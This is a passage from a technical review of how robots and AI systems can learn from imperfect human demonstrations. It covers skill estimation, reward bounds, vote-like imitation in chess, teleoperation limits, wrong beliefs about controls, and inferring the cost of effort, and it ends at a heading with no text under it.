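Expertise can depend on the situation, so the program learns a list of numbers for each state, representing the skills it requires, and one for each person, representing the skills they have. It multiplies the matching entries, adds the products and converts the total into a value of ρ. Training adjusts the policy and the lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. When a low-rated person does something odd, the random part of the formula accounts for most of it, so the policy hardly changes to fit it.

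This raises another identifiability problem. Suppose demonstrators in some state go left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent. They could be following the best policy exactly, or the best policy could be to always go left and they could have an expertise of 0.4. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can identify the best policy if it already knows which skills each state requires and the states share those skills in suitable ways. More demonstrators make these conditions easier to meet. In practice, the program has to learn the skills from the same data.

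The method's results on human data are encouraging but modest. Six people, two in each of three skill groups, steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of their recordings, the method averaged a success rate of 66.4 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for a strong version of ordinary behavioral cloning. With recordings from only the least skilled pair, the method succeeded 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 39.3 percent for behavioral cloning. With all six people's recordings, both methods reached 78.0 percent. This was better than either did with the most skilled pair alone, so the weaker demonstrators' recordings were worth including.

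In chess endgames, estimated expertise rose with players' ratings across five groups, from 0.921 to 0.933, though the program had no access to the ratings. The top two groups had nearly equal estimates.

The clearest gain came from simulated demonstrators with different strengths. Each of three demonstrators was expert at one of three tasks, such as crossing a strip of lava through a narrow gap, and acted almost entirely at random on the other two. The best demonstrator averaged a reward of 0.44, while the learned policy averaged 0.70. But when all three demonstrators were good at every task, the policy scored 0.89, a little below their 0.94.

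In this model, a demonstrator's expertise is how closely they follow a policy that the program learns from the same group of demonstrators. If most of them make the same mistake, the program can treat it as part of the best policy and rate a demonstrator who avoids it as a novice.

Beliaev and Pedarsani's later method allows people to be consistently wrong as well as unsteady. Each person has their own β and their own *bias*, a deviation from the shared reward. In a simulated moon-landing game with biased and unsteady demonstrators, the resulting policy achieved 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.68 times for the same kind of IRL without these additions. But a shared reward of zero can also fit the data if individual biases account for all the behavior, so the researchers penalize large biases. They offer no guarantee that the method recovers a better reward than standard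 IRL. In their grid world, they drew each demonstrator's bias independently from a distribution centered on zero. Such biases tend to cancel out across people, which helps the method, but a bias that everyone shares would look like part of the shared reward.

A personal deviation is not necessarily an error. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, use nearly the same sum of a shared task reward and a personal term, but they interpret the personal term as a preferred strategy and assume that everyone performs nearly optimally. Recordings alone cannot show whether a table tennis player's unusual stroke is a weakness or a style, so the interpretation depends on that assumption.

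### Limits on how bad a demonstrator can be

Kim and colleagues ask for a *declared bound* for each demonstrator, which is the most that person's return can fall short of the best possible return. They then keep every reward consistent with all the bounds and call these rewards the *feasible reward set*. This method doesn't require a model of how demonstrators slip.

Suppose someone shows path B and has a declared bound of 3. Then

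R(A) − R(B) ≤ 3 and R(C) − R(B) ≤ 3

The true rewards of 10, 7 and 3 satisfy both conditions. Standard IRL would exclude them because it requires R(A) ≤ R(B). If a second person drags the cup along path C and has a bound of 7, their demonstration adds the conditions R(A) − R(C) ≤ 7 and R(B) − R(C) ≤ 7. A reward has to satisfy all four conditions to stay in the set, so each new demonstrator can only shrink it.

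The general version works the same way. Let dₖ(s, a) be the share of time, with later moments discounted, that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. Their return, up to a constant factor, is the sum of r(s, a) × dₖ(s, a), which is linear in the reward. The condition is

best possible return under r − k's return under r ≤ eₖ

where eₖ is the declared bound. Written out for every alternative policy, this is a list of linear inequalities, and standard software for linear programming can search the rewards that satisfy them.

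Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how far the truly best policy can fall short of optimal under any reward left in the set. The first applies when some weighted mix of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy. If d is the mix's pattern of behavior, e the same weighted mix of their bounds, and d* the best policy's pattern, then

shortfall ≤ Σ |d(s, a) − d*(s, a)| + e

The second guarantee does not need anyone close to optimal. It needs demonstrators who between them expose every badly wrong reward. Take a wrong reward, under which the best policy falls short by more than some tolerance δ, and a right reward, under which that policy is optimal. Some demonstrator k must meet two conditions. Under the right reward, k's shortfall has to be within δ of the declared bound. And switching from the right reward to the wrong one must not reduce the best policy's lead over k.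 Then

k's shortfall under the wrong reward > δ + (eₖ − δ) = eₖ

This violates the bound for demonstrator k and so removes the wrong reward from the set. If there is such a demonstrator for every badly wrong reward, the shortfall is at most δ.

Both guarantees assume that the declared bounds do not exclude the true reward. If someone declared a bound of 1 for the person who shows path B, the true rewards would violate it. Generous bounds are safe but weaken the result, and the second guarantee fails if they are too loose. Whoever declares the bounds has to judge how far a person is from the best possible performance, perhaps without ever having seen the best. When nobody knows how far that is, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while checking performance, which requires some other measure of success.

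The bounds also limit how badly people can perform, but still allow them to perform perfectly. If everyone shows path B, a reward that ranks B first satisfies every bound, however many people take part. Even a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies them all. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues pick one that separates the demonstrators as far as possible from a baseline policy that they assume is worse.

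They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced the best policy's average shortfall under the learned reward from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The method's improvement supports the second guarantee, since no demonstrator was close to optimal. But maximum-entropy IRL used a β of 1 for every demonstrator, so the comparison does not show how it would have done with estimated values.

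### When a crowd of weak players beats its best member

A model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform every demonstrator, even without estimates of their skill. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in human chess games. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, with limits of 1300 and 1500 for the other two. The networks learned from the text of the games and were not given the rules.

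A network that reproduces the players' moves in their original proportions cannot beat the best player. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where each player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. The network's expected reward is then the average of the players' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

The result changes at a low *temperature*, a setting that shifts probability toward the most likely moves. Near zero, the network almost always plays the move it predicts is most common, as if the players had voted. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in some position and the other 60 percent split evenly among six bad ones. A network that copies these proportions plays the best move 40 percent of the time. With the temperature near zero, it plays that move almost every time, because each bad move gets only 10 percent.

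At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The vote helped most in a small number of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, so removing the blunders can improve play a great deal.

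The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. The stronger players' moves did vary less in positions common enough to measure. This suggests that the method needs varied errors, but the evidence comes from only three networks.

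In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways to surpass the demonstrators: removing their errors, which they call *skill denoising*, *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. The simulation in which each demonstrator had one specialty is closer to skill selection, because the learned policy had to follow different demonstrators on different tasks.

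A vote makes shared errors worse. If 45 percent of players find the best move and the other 55 percent all make the same tempting mistake, copying the proportions produces the best move 45 percent of the time, but a vote never produces it. With the cup, everyone whose success rate on path A is below 70 percent has the same good reason to show path B. If that describes most of the demonstrators, the vote selects path B, the detour.

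## Demonstrators with restricted controls or wrong beliefs about them

A joystick imposes the same limits on everyone who uses it. Suppose the stick can move the robot arm along only one axis at a time. To move the cup up and to the right, even a skilled person has to lift it, switch axes and then slide it sideways. The resulting corners and pauses appear in every recording, so averaging and voting don't remove them, although they would remove the random slips of an unsteady hand.

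People can also share a wrong idea of what the control stick does, and then their steering makes sense only for the machine they imagine. To learn what they want, a program has to account for which movements they could make and what they expected those movements to do.

### What remote control costs

The Astribot Team (2025), in *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation*, timed two chores done by hand and by *teleoperation*, which means controlling a robot from a distance. The operators wore a virtual-reality headset and moved handheld controllers, and the robot's arms followed.

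| Task | By hand | Expert operator | Non-expert operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving nine items on a table | 8.42 s | 10.80 s | 15.93 s |
| Sorting four items into two drawers | 7.12 s | 10.07 s | 16.82 s |

The expert took 28 percent longer than a person working by hand on the first task and 41 percent longer on the second. The non-expert took 89 and 136 percent longer. If the non-expert practiced until they matched the expert, about a third of that extra time would remain. The developer reported these figures for a system designed to feel natural, and a stick that moves one axis at a time would probably slow people down more.

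Some controls make a behavior impossible to demonstrate. *ALOHA Lightning* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of demonstrating with a two-armed robot. In *puppeteering*, the operator moves a second pair of arms and the robot copies them. In *kinesthetic teaching*, the operator holds the robot's own arms and guides them while the motors cancel the arms' weight. With puppeteering, nobody managed to toss a ball from one arm to the other and catch it. After kinesthetic demonstrations, the robot did it by itself in half of its attempts.

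Seven volunteers with little or no teleoperation experience also tried to put a battery into a remote control as fast as they could. They took less than half as long with kinesthetic teaching as with puppeteering. The gap was even wider between policies trained on the two kinds of demonstration. The policy trained on puppeteered demonstrations took 17.87 seconds and succeeded 55 percent of the time, while the one trained on kinesthetic demonstrations took 5.70 seconds and succeeded 85 percent of the time. Time pressure may explain part of that difference, because the people who gave the kinesthetic demonstrations worked against a timer.

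### Running the same path faster

If the controls only make people slow, engineers can try playing the demonstrations back faster, but this works only up to a point. When Yao and colleagues doubled the rate at which the puppeteered policy issued commands, its success rate with the battery fell from 55 to 15 percent.

Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, trace such failures to a limit on how far the arm can move per command. In their simulated tasks the limit was 5 centimeters along each axis, and human operators used only a third to two-thirds of it. To double the speed, a program merges each pair of commands into one. Two movements of 2 centimeters become one of 4, which the arm can carry out, but movements of 4 and 3 centimeters become one of 7, and the arm stops at 5. When a policy trained on the merged data gives such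 a command, the arm falls short of the position that followed it in the data.

When the task was moving a can, merging every pair of commands pushed 60 percent of commands over the limit, and the retrained policy succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent at the original speed. Merging commands in threes reduced the success rate to 1 percent. Li, Liu and Zhao therefore merge commands only when the arm can carry out the sum. With at most two commands per merge, the policy succeeded 96 percent of the time and needed 92 steps instead of 110.

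Other researchers report larger gains. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) first train a policy on the slow recordings, then thin out the stretches where that policy is least certain what to do next, which probably need less precision. Their robots ran up to 3 times faster. *SAIL* (2025) reports real robots moving up to 3.2 times as fast as in the demonstrations, and *SpeedTuning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the speed at which an existing policy runs. These maximums come from different robots and tasks, so they do not show which method is best.

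A faster pace can also come from other people's demonstrations. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, train a model to predict how fast a quicker demonstrator would move along each stretch of a path. They then keep every recorded path but replace its timing. In a cup-stacking test on a real robot, they retimed all the demonstrations to match the pace of the shortest quarter of them. The resulting policy took 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 for one trained on the original timing, and both succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. A policy trained only on the shortest quarter succeeded in 9 of 30, so the robot evidently still learned where to move from the slower demonstrations.

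All these methods treat slowness as unwanted. That is reasonable for stacking empty cups, but someone carrying a full cup may move slowly to avoid spilling it. The methods also don't change the route, so a robot that speeds up the joystick recording would go around the same corners faster.

### Rewarding progress toward the goal

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, let the robot find a new route. They assume that the demonstrator is competent and reaches the right goal, but has a smaller set of actions to choose from than the robot. Their method, LfCD-GRIP, infers a reward that does not depend on actions.

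The program learns a score f for how close each state is to the goal. In a demonstration that lasts T steps, the state at step t gets the target score

f(sₜ) = δ^(T − t)

where δ is a number slightly below 1. If δ is 0.95, the goal itself scores 1, a state ten steps before it scores 0.60, and a state fifty steps before it scores 0.08. The robot's reward for moving from state s to state s′ is f(s′) − f(s). A diagonal movement therefore earns as much as the progress it makes, even though nobody could demonstrate it.

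The sum of these rewards along a path equals the final score minus the first one, however long the path is. The discount factor γ favors short paths because it makes early progress worth more.

An earlier method used the same reward, but it also trained the scores of states the robot reached by itself toward zero. A shortcut through unfamiliar states then looked like a move away from the goal. LfCD-GRIP corrects this in two steps:

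1. It tests how confident the scoring network is about each new state. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the scores vary. If they vary less than the most variable score among the demonstrated states, the program trusts the new state's score.
2. It looks for stretches of the robot's own path that begin and end in trusted states, and fills in the scores between them.

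Suppose the robot leaves a trusted state that is 20 steps from the goal by the demonstrator's route, and four steps later reaches another that is 10 steps away by that route. These two states score 0.36 and 0.60. The program spreads the progress evenly, treating the three states in between as 17.5, 15 and 12.5 steps away, so they score 0.41, 0.46 and 0.53. The shortcut now earns a reward at every step. Early in training the program mostly ignores these filled-in scores, because the network can be wrong even when its confidence is high. When Li, Jain and colleagues removed this precaution in one simulated task, the robot failed to learn the task.

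In a grid where the demonstrator could not move diagonally, the demonstrated path took 32 steps and the shortest possible path took 24. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, while every other method averaged more than 32. In a maze where the demonstrator could accelerate only weakly, demonstrations averaged 264 steps and LfCD-GRIP averaged about 100. The earlier method took 113 steps, so most of the improvement in the maze came from ignoring the demonstrator's actions rather than from filling in scores.

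For the test on a real arm, people used a game controller to demonstrate picking up a cube in a simulator. The controller's buttons moved the arm along one axis at a time. The researchers trained the policies in simulation and then transferred them to the arm. Behavioral cloning took 100 seconds and LfCD-GRIP took 12, about eight times faster (the paper says ten). The task was simple because the cube started in one of three places, the gripper always pointed down, and the robot received the cube's position instead of having to find it with a camera.

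The method needs a task with a recognizable end state, such as a cube in the air or a cup on a coaster, so it does not suit stirring a sauce. It also attributes the demonstrator's whole route to the controls. If someone steers the cup around a laptop on purpose, a reward for progress could send the robot straight over the laptop.

To interpret the detour, a program has to know whether the person could have gone straight. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, studied a similar problem in a shopping task. A person and a robot collected items from a list that only the person knew, and there were some items that each of them could not pick up. A robot that didn't know the person's limits could mistake an item they couldn't pick up for one they didn't want. Lee and colleagues therefore separated what people try from what they manage:

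P(next state | state, action) = Σ P(next state | state, outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The sum runs over two outcomes, success and failure, and the last factor is the person's capability. The robot estimates this capability by counting how often each kind of action succeeds. In experiments that included 28 people, teams whose robot kept track of capabilities earned higher rewards. However, the robot could see each attempt and its result. Counting can't estimate how capable someone is of taking the straight route from a recording in which they never attempt it.

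### When a wrong belief looks like a goal

Suppose the cup starts at position 0 and the person wants it on a coaster 10 centimeters to the right. They can push the stick gently, which moves the arm at 10 centimeters per second, or fully, which moves it at 20. Each push lasts one second. The arm responds at once, but the person believes it takes half a second to start moving. So they expect a full push to move the cup for only half a second, carrying it exactly 10 centimeters.

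| Cup at | Person's push | Where they expect the cup to go | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | full, to the right | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 20 cm | full, to the left | 10 cm | 0 cm |

If the person doesn't revise their belief, the cup keeps swinging between 0 and 20. A gentle push from either end would put it on the coaster, but they never use one. Ordinary IRL assumes that they know what the stick does, so it infers that they are avoiding the coaster and assigns a high reward to the two ends and a low one to the middle. A robot trained on that reward would move the cup to one of the ends instead of the coaster.

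### Fitting beliefs on tasks with known goals

A person's *internal dynamics model* is what they believe their actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) look for the model under which someone's odd actions would have been nearly optimal. They fit the model on tasks whose goals they already know, then use it to infer the person's goal in new tasks.

Let T be the person's beliefs, so that T(s′ | s, a) is the probability they give to ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Let Q(s, a) be the value they expect from that action, including everything that follows. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so the probability π(a | s) that they take action a is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Their values have to be consistent with their beliefs:

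Q(s, a) = expected value, under T, of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

V(s) is the value of being in state s. It is close to the value of the best action when that action is much better than the rest. In ordinary IRL, T is how the machine really works and R is unknown. Reddy and colleagues reverse this for the training tasks, where R is known and T is not. Their program minimizes

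− Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − expected value under T of (Rᵢ + γVᵢ)]²

The index i runs over the training tasks. The first part makes the recorded actions probable. The second penalizes values inconsistent with the beliefs, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. Each task has its own Q because its goal is different, but all tasks share one T.

Several tasks are useful because they share T. With a single task, the program could explain any recording by assuming the person thought every button they pressed would take them straight to the target. With several targets, that explanation would require the same button in the same place to lead to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried allowing only beliefs in which each button does something that one of the real buttons could do. In a simulated grid, this helped when the user confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but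 gave mixed results when the confusion varied by location.

In another simulation, the user steered a moving point without allowing for inertia, so the point swung around the target or flew off the screen. From 49 training tasks, the program correctly inferred that this user believed there was no inertia. Real people may make the same mistake, since Reddy and colleagues cite a classic study in which people tended to ignore or underestimate inertia.

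They also tested their method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The goal was known, and there were nine possible landing sites. People crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the internal dynamics model that best explained their play was a slower version of the game. To help players, the computer used this model to predict where they expected each button press to send the craft, then took the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game.

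Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. With help, they made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and that they had landed between the flags from 1.92 to 4.00. The computer helped each player using a model fitted to earlier players, and a model fitted to the player's own rounds was the same, so the players seem to have largely shared the same error.

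The study is weaker evidence that the players held false beliefs. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, and a slower craft would also be easier to fly for someone who understood the physics but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know how a system works but plan with a simpler version of it to save mental work. A fitted model could predict what players were trying to do in any of these cases. The experiment with people tested only whether the model could help them play, and the researchers tested whether it improved reward inference only on simulated users. In those simulations, IRL failed when it assumed that users with mixed-up buttons knew what the buttons did, and recovered accurate rewards when it used the fitted beliefs.

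### Why behavior alone cannot separate beliefs from rewards

It would be convenient to infer beliefs and rewards together, without any known goals. In general the recordings do not contain enough information. They can show at most how the person values each action, which is Q. Now choose any belief T at all, and define the reward as

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of V(s′) under T)

This makes Q consistent with T. A person with that belief and that reward would act exactly as recorded, so any belief fits the data perfectly if engineers can choose the reward to match. More recordings of the same task give a more precise estimate of Q but don't help engineers divide it between reward and belief.

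In the cup example, the first push could equally well come from a person who wants the cup at 20 centimeters and understands the stick, or from one who wants it at 10 and expects a delay. Reddy and colleagues write that their method can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too difficult to learn. In their simulated grid, a method that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first, from known goals.

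One way to separate them is to restrict the possible explanations. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) do this in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* for neuroscience, where researchers want to know why animals act suboptimally. *Inverse rational control* assumes that an animal acts optimally for its own rewards and its own, possibly wrong, model of the world. Researchers define a family of such animals with parameters θ, which describe the dynamics they assume, the noise in their senses and how much they value each outcome. They train one neural network, which takes θ as an input, to act optimally for any member of the family. Then they search for the θ that makes the recorded behavior most probable.

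Kwon and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent sees a "firefly" flash briefly and has to stop near where it was. With no landmarks, the agent has to work out its position from how the ground seems to move past. Using 500 simulated trials, the method recovered values of θ close to the true ones. But the simulated agent belonged to the family of agents that the method searched, all of which shared the same basic task. The test does not show what the method would infer about an animal or a person whose beliefs had some other form.

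Varied situations can also help if something stays the same across them. Assume that the person steering the cup wants it in one fixed place. If the person understood the stick, the push from 0 would imply a goal of 20, while the push from 20 would imply a goal of 0. Both pushes fit a single goal only if the person expects a half-second delay, which puts the goal at 10. This conclusion depends on assuming a fixed goal, since someone who enjoyed swinging the cup back and forth would produce the same recordings.

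Engineers could also let the person carry the cup by hand, so that their beliefs about the controls don't matter, or show them the cup at 0, 10 and 20 centimeters and ask which position is best. Someone who is wrong about how the stick works can still see when the cup is on the coaster. Once engineers know the goal from the person's answer, they can use the person's pushes on the stick to infer the delay they expect.

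## Demonstrators who save effort

Someone who has a steady hand and knows exactly what the stick does may still take an easier path because the best one is tiring. Engineers can correct for this with simple arithmetic if they know how much effort each path takes and how much the person minds it, but finding out those two things is much harder.

### The cup example with effort included

A demonstrator who saves effort picks a path b with probability proportional to

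exp(β × [R(b) − λC(b)])

The weight λ converts the effort C(b) into points of task reward. If C counts the seconds spent holding the stick, a λ of 0.5 means the person would give up half a point of task reward to avoid one more second. In the cup example, the effort is already in points, so λ is 1.

| Path | Task reward | Effort | Net value | Share of demonstrations at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
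| A: smooth lift | 10 | 6 | 4 | 26% |
| B: detour | 7 | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| C: dragging the cup | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3.5% |

The share for path A, for instance, is exp(4) / [exp(4) + exp(5) + exp(2)], which is 54.6 / 210.4.

IRL infers task rewards from these shares. If it ignores effort and assumes a β of 1, it treats the natural logarithm of the ratio between two shares as the difference in task reward. The person shows B 2.7 times as often as A, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so IRL puts B one point above A. It also puts A two points above C.

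Engineers correct the result by adding each path's effort back. If C counts as 0, the algorithm's rewards are 2 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. With the effort added, they become 8, 5 and 1. Path A is 3 points above B, and B is 4 points above C, as in the true task rewards. Comparisons give A the same 3-point lead over B without any correction, because watching path A takes no more effort than watching path B. At a β of 1, a judge picks A over B 95 percent of the time.

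This correction relies on the minority of recordings that show path A, and a more consistent person produces fewer of them. At a β of 10, that person would show B about 22,000 times for every time they showed A. If every recording shows B, engineers learn only that R(A) − 6 is no higher than R(B) − 2, so path A could be up to 4 points better than B, or it could be worse.

### Misjudging the cost of effort

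Suppose the engineers know how much effort each path takes but have to guess λ. Their estimate of A's lead over B is then

−1 + 4λ

Any guess above 0.25 ranks A first, so a rough guess can get the order right. Ignoring effort is the same as guessing 0.

Guessing λ too high causes a different problem. Suppose path D takes the cup the long way around the table, with a task reward of 6 and an effort of 5, so it is worse and more tiring than B. Its net value is 1, which is 4 points below B's, and it takes 3 points more effort, so the corrected difference is −4 + 3λ. With the true λ of 1, D correctly comes out 1 point below B, but with a λ of 2, it comes out 2 points above. A robot trained on that reward would favor some paths just because people find them tiring.

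The right λ also varies from person to person. *Study protocol TransTAM*, a plan for research on emotional disorders, cites evidence that people with major depression find physical effort more burdensome than healthy people do. If engineers use one λ for a whole group, they will correct too little for some people and too much for others.

### Too tiring, too difficult or simply worse

A second person finds none of the paths tiring but would spill the coffee on 40 percent of attempts at path A. Their expected task reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for A and 7 for B. This 1-point gap is the same as for the person who saves effort, so if A and B were the only paths, each person would choose A 27 percent of the time. A third person, who finds A neither tiring nor difficult but likes it less and gives it a task reward of 6, would also choose A 27 percent of the time.

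Spills would identify the second person if engineers keep the failed recordings. But if all three people are very consistent, they almost never attempt path A, and their recordings look the same. The robot should carry the cup along path A for the first two people, if it can do so reliably, and along path B for the third.

One way to tell them apart is to change the effort but keep the task the same. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments can identify their rewards up to a constant, as long as actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Changing the effort uses a similar idea. Suppose a motor halves the effort of every path. For the first person, the net value of A rises from 4 to 7 and the net value of B rises from 5 to 6, so they switch to A.

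The same test measures how much better they think A is. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is

β × [R(A) − R(B)] − βλ × [C(A) − C(B)]

The log odds are −1 with full effort and +1 with half. Extending the line to zero effort gives +3, which is A's lead in task reward. Engineers need to know only that the motor halves the effort, not λ or the original amount of effort. For the other two people, the log odds stay at −1 with or without the motor, unless a lighter stick also makes the second person's hand steadier.

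Judgments supply the rest of the answer. The second person prefers A when they watch clips of both paths, and the third prefers B.

| Why the person shows B | After the effort is halved | When they judge clips |
|---|---|---|
| A is too tiring | shows A | prefers A |
| They would often spill on A | shows B | prefers A |
| They think A is worse | shows B | prefers B |

An engineer who only wants to know what the robot should do doesn't need the motor, because the judgments alone are enough to distinguish the third person from the first two.

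Changing a known reward is less useful. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) show in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how to find hidden rewards by giving one person a series of tasks. In their simplest procedure, the person can stay in a state with an unknown value or leave for one worth 0. The program adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and records whether the person stays. If they stay despite a penalty of 0.5, the hidden value is at least 0.5. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so seven choices are enough to estimate a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.008.

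The procedure assumes that people always choose optimally, and it cannot remove the effect of effort from its estimates. A bonus of slightly more than 1 point would persuade the first person to show A. Engineers could infer from this that A's net value is 1 point below B's, but the third person would switch at the same bonus.

### Inferring value from the costs people accept

People make similar corrections when they watch each other. They recognize that someone who eats an apple may prefer bananas, but not enough to go out and buy one. According to a psychological theory called the *naive utility calculus*, observers assume that others choose actions to maximize reward minus cost, and use this assumption to infer what they want from what they do.

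Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether 80 infants reason this way. In the first experiment, infants watched an animated circle approach a square or a triangle. A barrier fell in its path, and the circle either jumped over it or turned back. It jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back from a medium one. For the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier and turned back from a high one. If the circle maximizes reward minus cost, then

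C(low) < R(square) < C(medium) < R(triangle) < C(high)

The triangle must therefore be worth more to the circle than the square is. The infants then saw the circle choose between the two on level ground. Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect, and these infants looked longer when the circle chose the square.

Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps, to check that infants were not responding only to height or distance. Across all three experiments, infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the circle made the unexpected choice and 21.6 seconds when it made the expected one. The circle had reached both shapes equally often and with the same signs of emotion, so infants could have inferred which one it preferred only from the effort involved. In *Better Together*, a study of 14-month-olds, infants also looked longer when a character took the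 more effortful of two ways to the same goal.

Adults can make finer estimates. *The naïve utility calculus* reports that a model that jointly infers costs and rewards matched adults' conclusions better than one that infers only goals. *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* (Jara-Ettinger et al., 2020) extended the model to scenes with several objects and found that it predicted people's inferences with quantitative accuracy.

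These experiments show how observers reason, but they are weaker evidence that demonstrators behave this way, because the researchers animated the circle to follow the rule. The infants could rank the two shapes because they saw what the circle refused to do for each, as well as what it did. A recording of someone taking path B includes no such refusals, so it shows what they accepted but not how much easier path A would have to be for them to take it.

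Danger, like effort, can keep someone off a path. *Dangerous Ground*, a study of how one-year-olds understand danger, gives the example of El Capitan, a granite wall about 3,000 feet high. Climbing it always takes effort, but climbing it without safety gear is also dangerous. Similarly, someone steering a robot that carries hot coffee may avoid a path that passes close to their own hand. If the robot will later work alone, both the danger and the effort disappear, so engineers who correct only for the effort will still rank the path too low.

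### Estimating effort from movement

*Inverse optimal control* assumes that a person moves in a way that minimizes some cost, and searches for the cost that best explains their movements. Suppose a cursor is a distance d from its target, and a person moves it a distance u toward the target. They weigh the remaining error against the effort of moving:

cost = (d − u)² + c × u²

The cost is lowest when u = d / (1 + c), so if someone regularly covers 80 percent of the distance, c must be 0.25. Estimating c this way does not require them to repeat the task with less effort.

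*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) applies this approach to tasks in which people respond continuously to a changing stimulus, such as following a moving target with a mouse. The method estimates how much a person's movements vary, how effortful they find the movements, and how they believe the target moves. According to *Study protocol TransTAM*, a few minutes of such data are enough to learn about someone's perception and movement, while classical tasks need hundreds of separate decisions. In 2024, Straub and Rothkopf corrected a coding error in their comparison with classical tests. The error did not affect the models of tracking.

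The method has to estimate beliefs as well as effort costs, because a wrong belief can produce the same movements as an effort cost. Someone who thinks the cursor moves 25 percent farther than it does will also cover 80 percent of the distance, even if they have no effort cost.

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, study a related problem, in which people try to reach a target whose distance they see imperfectly. People combine what they see with a prior belief about how far away targets usually are. Someone who falls short may expect nearer targets or may be saving effort. The researchers train a neural network to produce the best action for many combinations of beliefs, noise and costs, then use it to find the combinations that fit a person's behavior. In simulations, a high effort cost with a belief in distant targets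 could explain the data about as well as a low effort cost with a belief in near ones.

Their solution is to make the target harder to see in some trials. Suppose the target is 200 centimeters away and two people both throw a beanbag 160 centimeters on average. The first has no prior belief about the distance and has an effort cost c of 0.25. The second ignores effort but expects targets at 100 centimeters, and gives that belief 40 percent of the weight:

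0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100 = 160

If the researchers blur the target enough to double the error in what people see, the first person still throws 160 centimeters on average. The second now relies more on their prior belief, which gets 73 percent of the weight under the standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates. Their average throw drops to 127 centimeters.

Straub and colleagues estimated both the effort cost and the prior belief precisely from 45 simulated trials at each of two levels of blur. With 90 trials at one level, the estimates were less certain and the two quantities were harder to separate.

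Results from real people were less clear. For one person who had to produce a given force, the best-fitting model included an effort cost, but the estimate of their prior belief depended heavily on which cost formula the researchers assumed. For one person who slid a virtual puck to a target, the researchers could not tell from the data which formula was right. Engineers who want to infer effort from ordinary recordings would have the same problem, and they also could not control how well the demonstrators could see.

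Effort cannot explain every detour, however. Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024), in *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, look for action costs that would make a set of observed plans optimal, and prove that such costs may not exist. In one of their examples, someone goes from A to B through C, and someone else goes from A to C through B. For both routes to be the cheapest available, the costs would have to satisfy

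cost(A to C) + cost(C to B) ≤ cost(A to B)

cost(A to B) + cost(B to C) ≤ cost(A to C)

Adding these and canceling the terms on both sides leaves cost(C to B) + cost(B to C) ≤ 0, which is impossible if every step has a positive cost. Either at least one traveler has made a mistake or their costs differ. Engineers can use such contradictions to reject an explanation based only on a shared effort cost.

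### Reducing the effort of lifting

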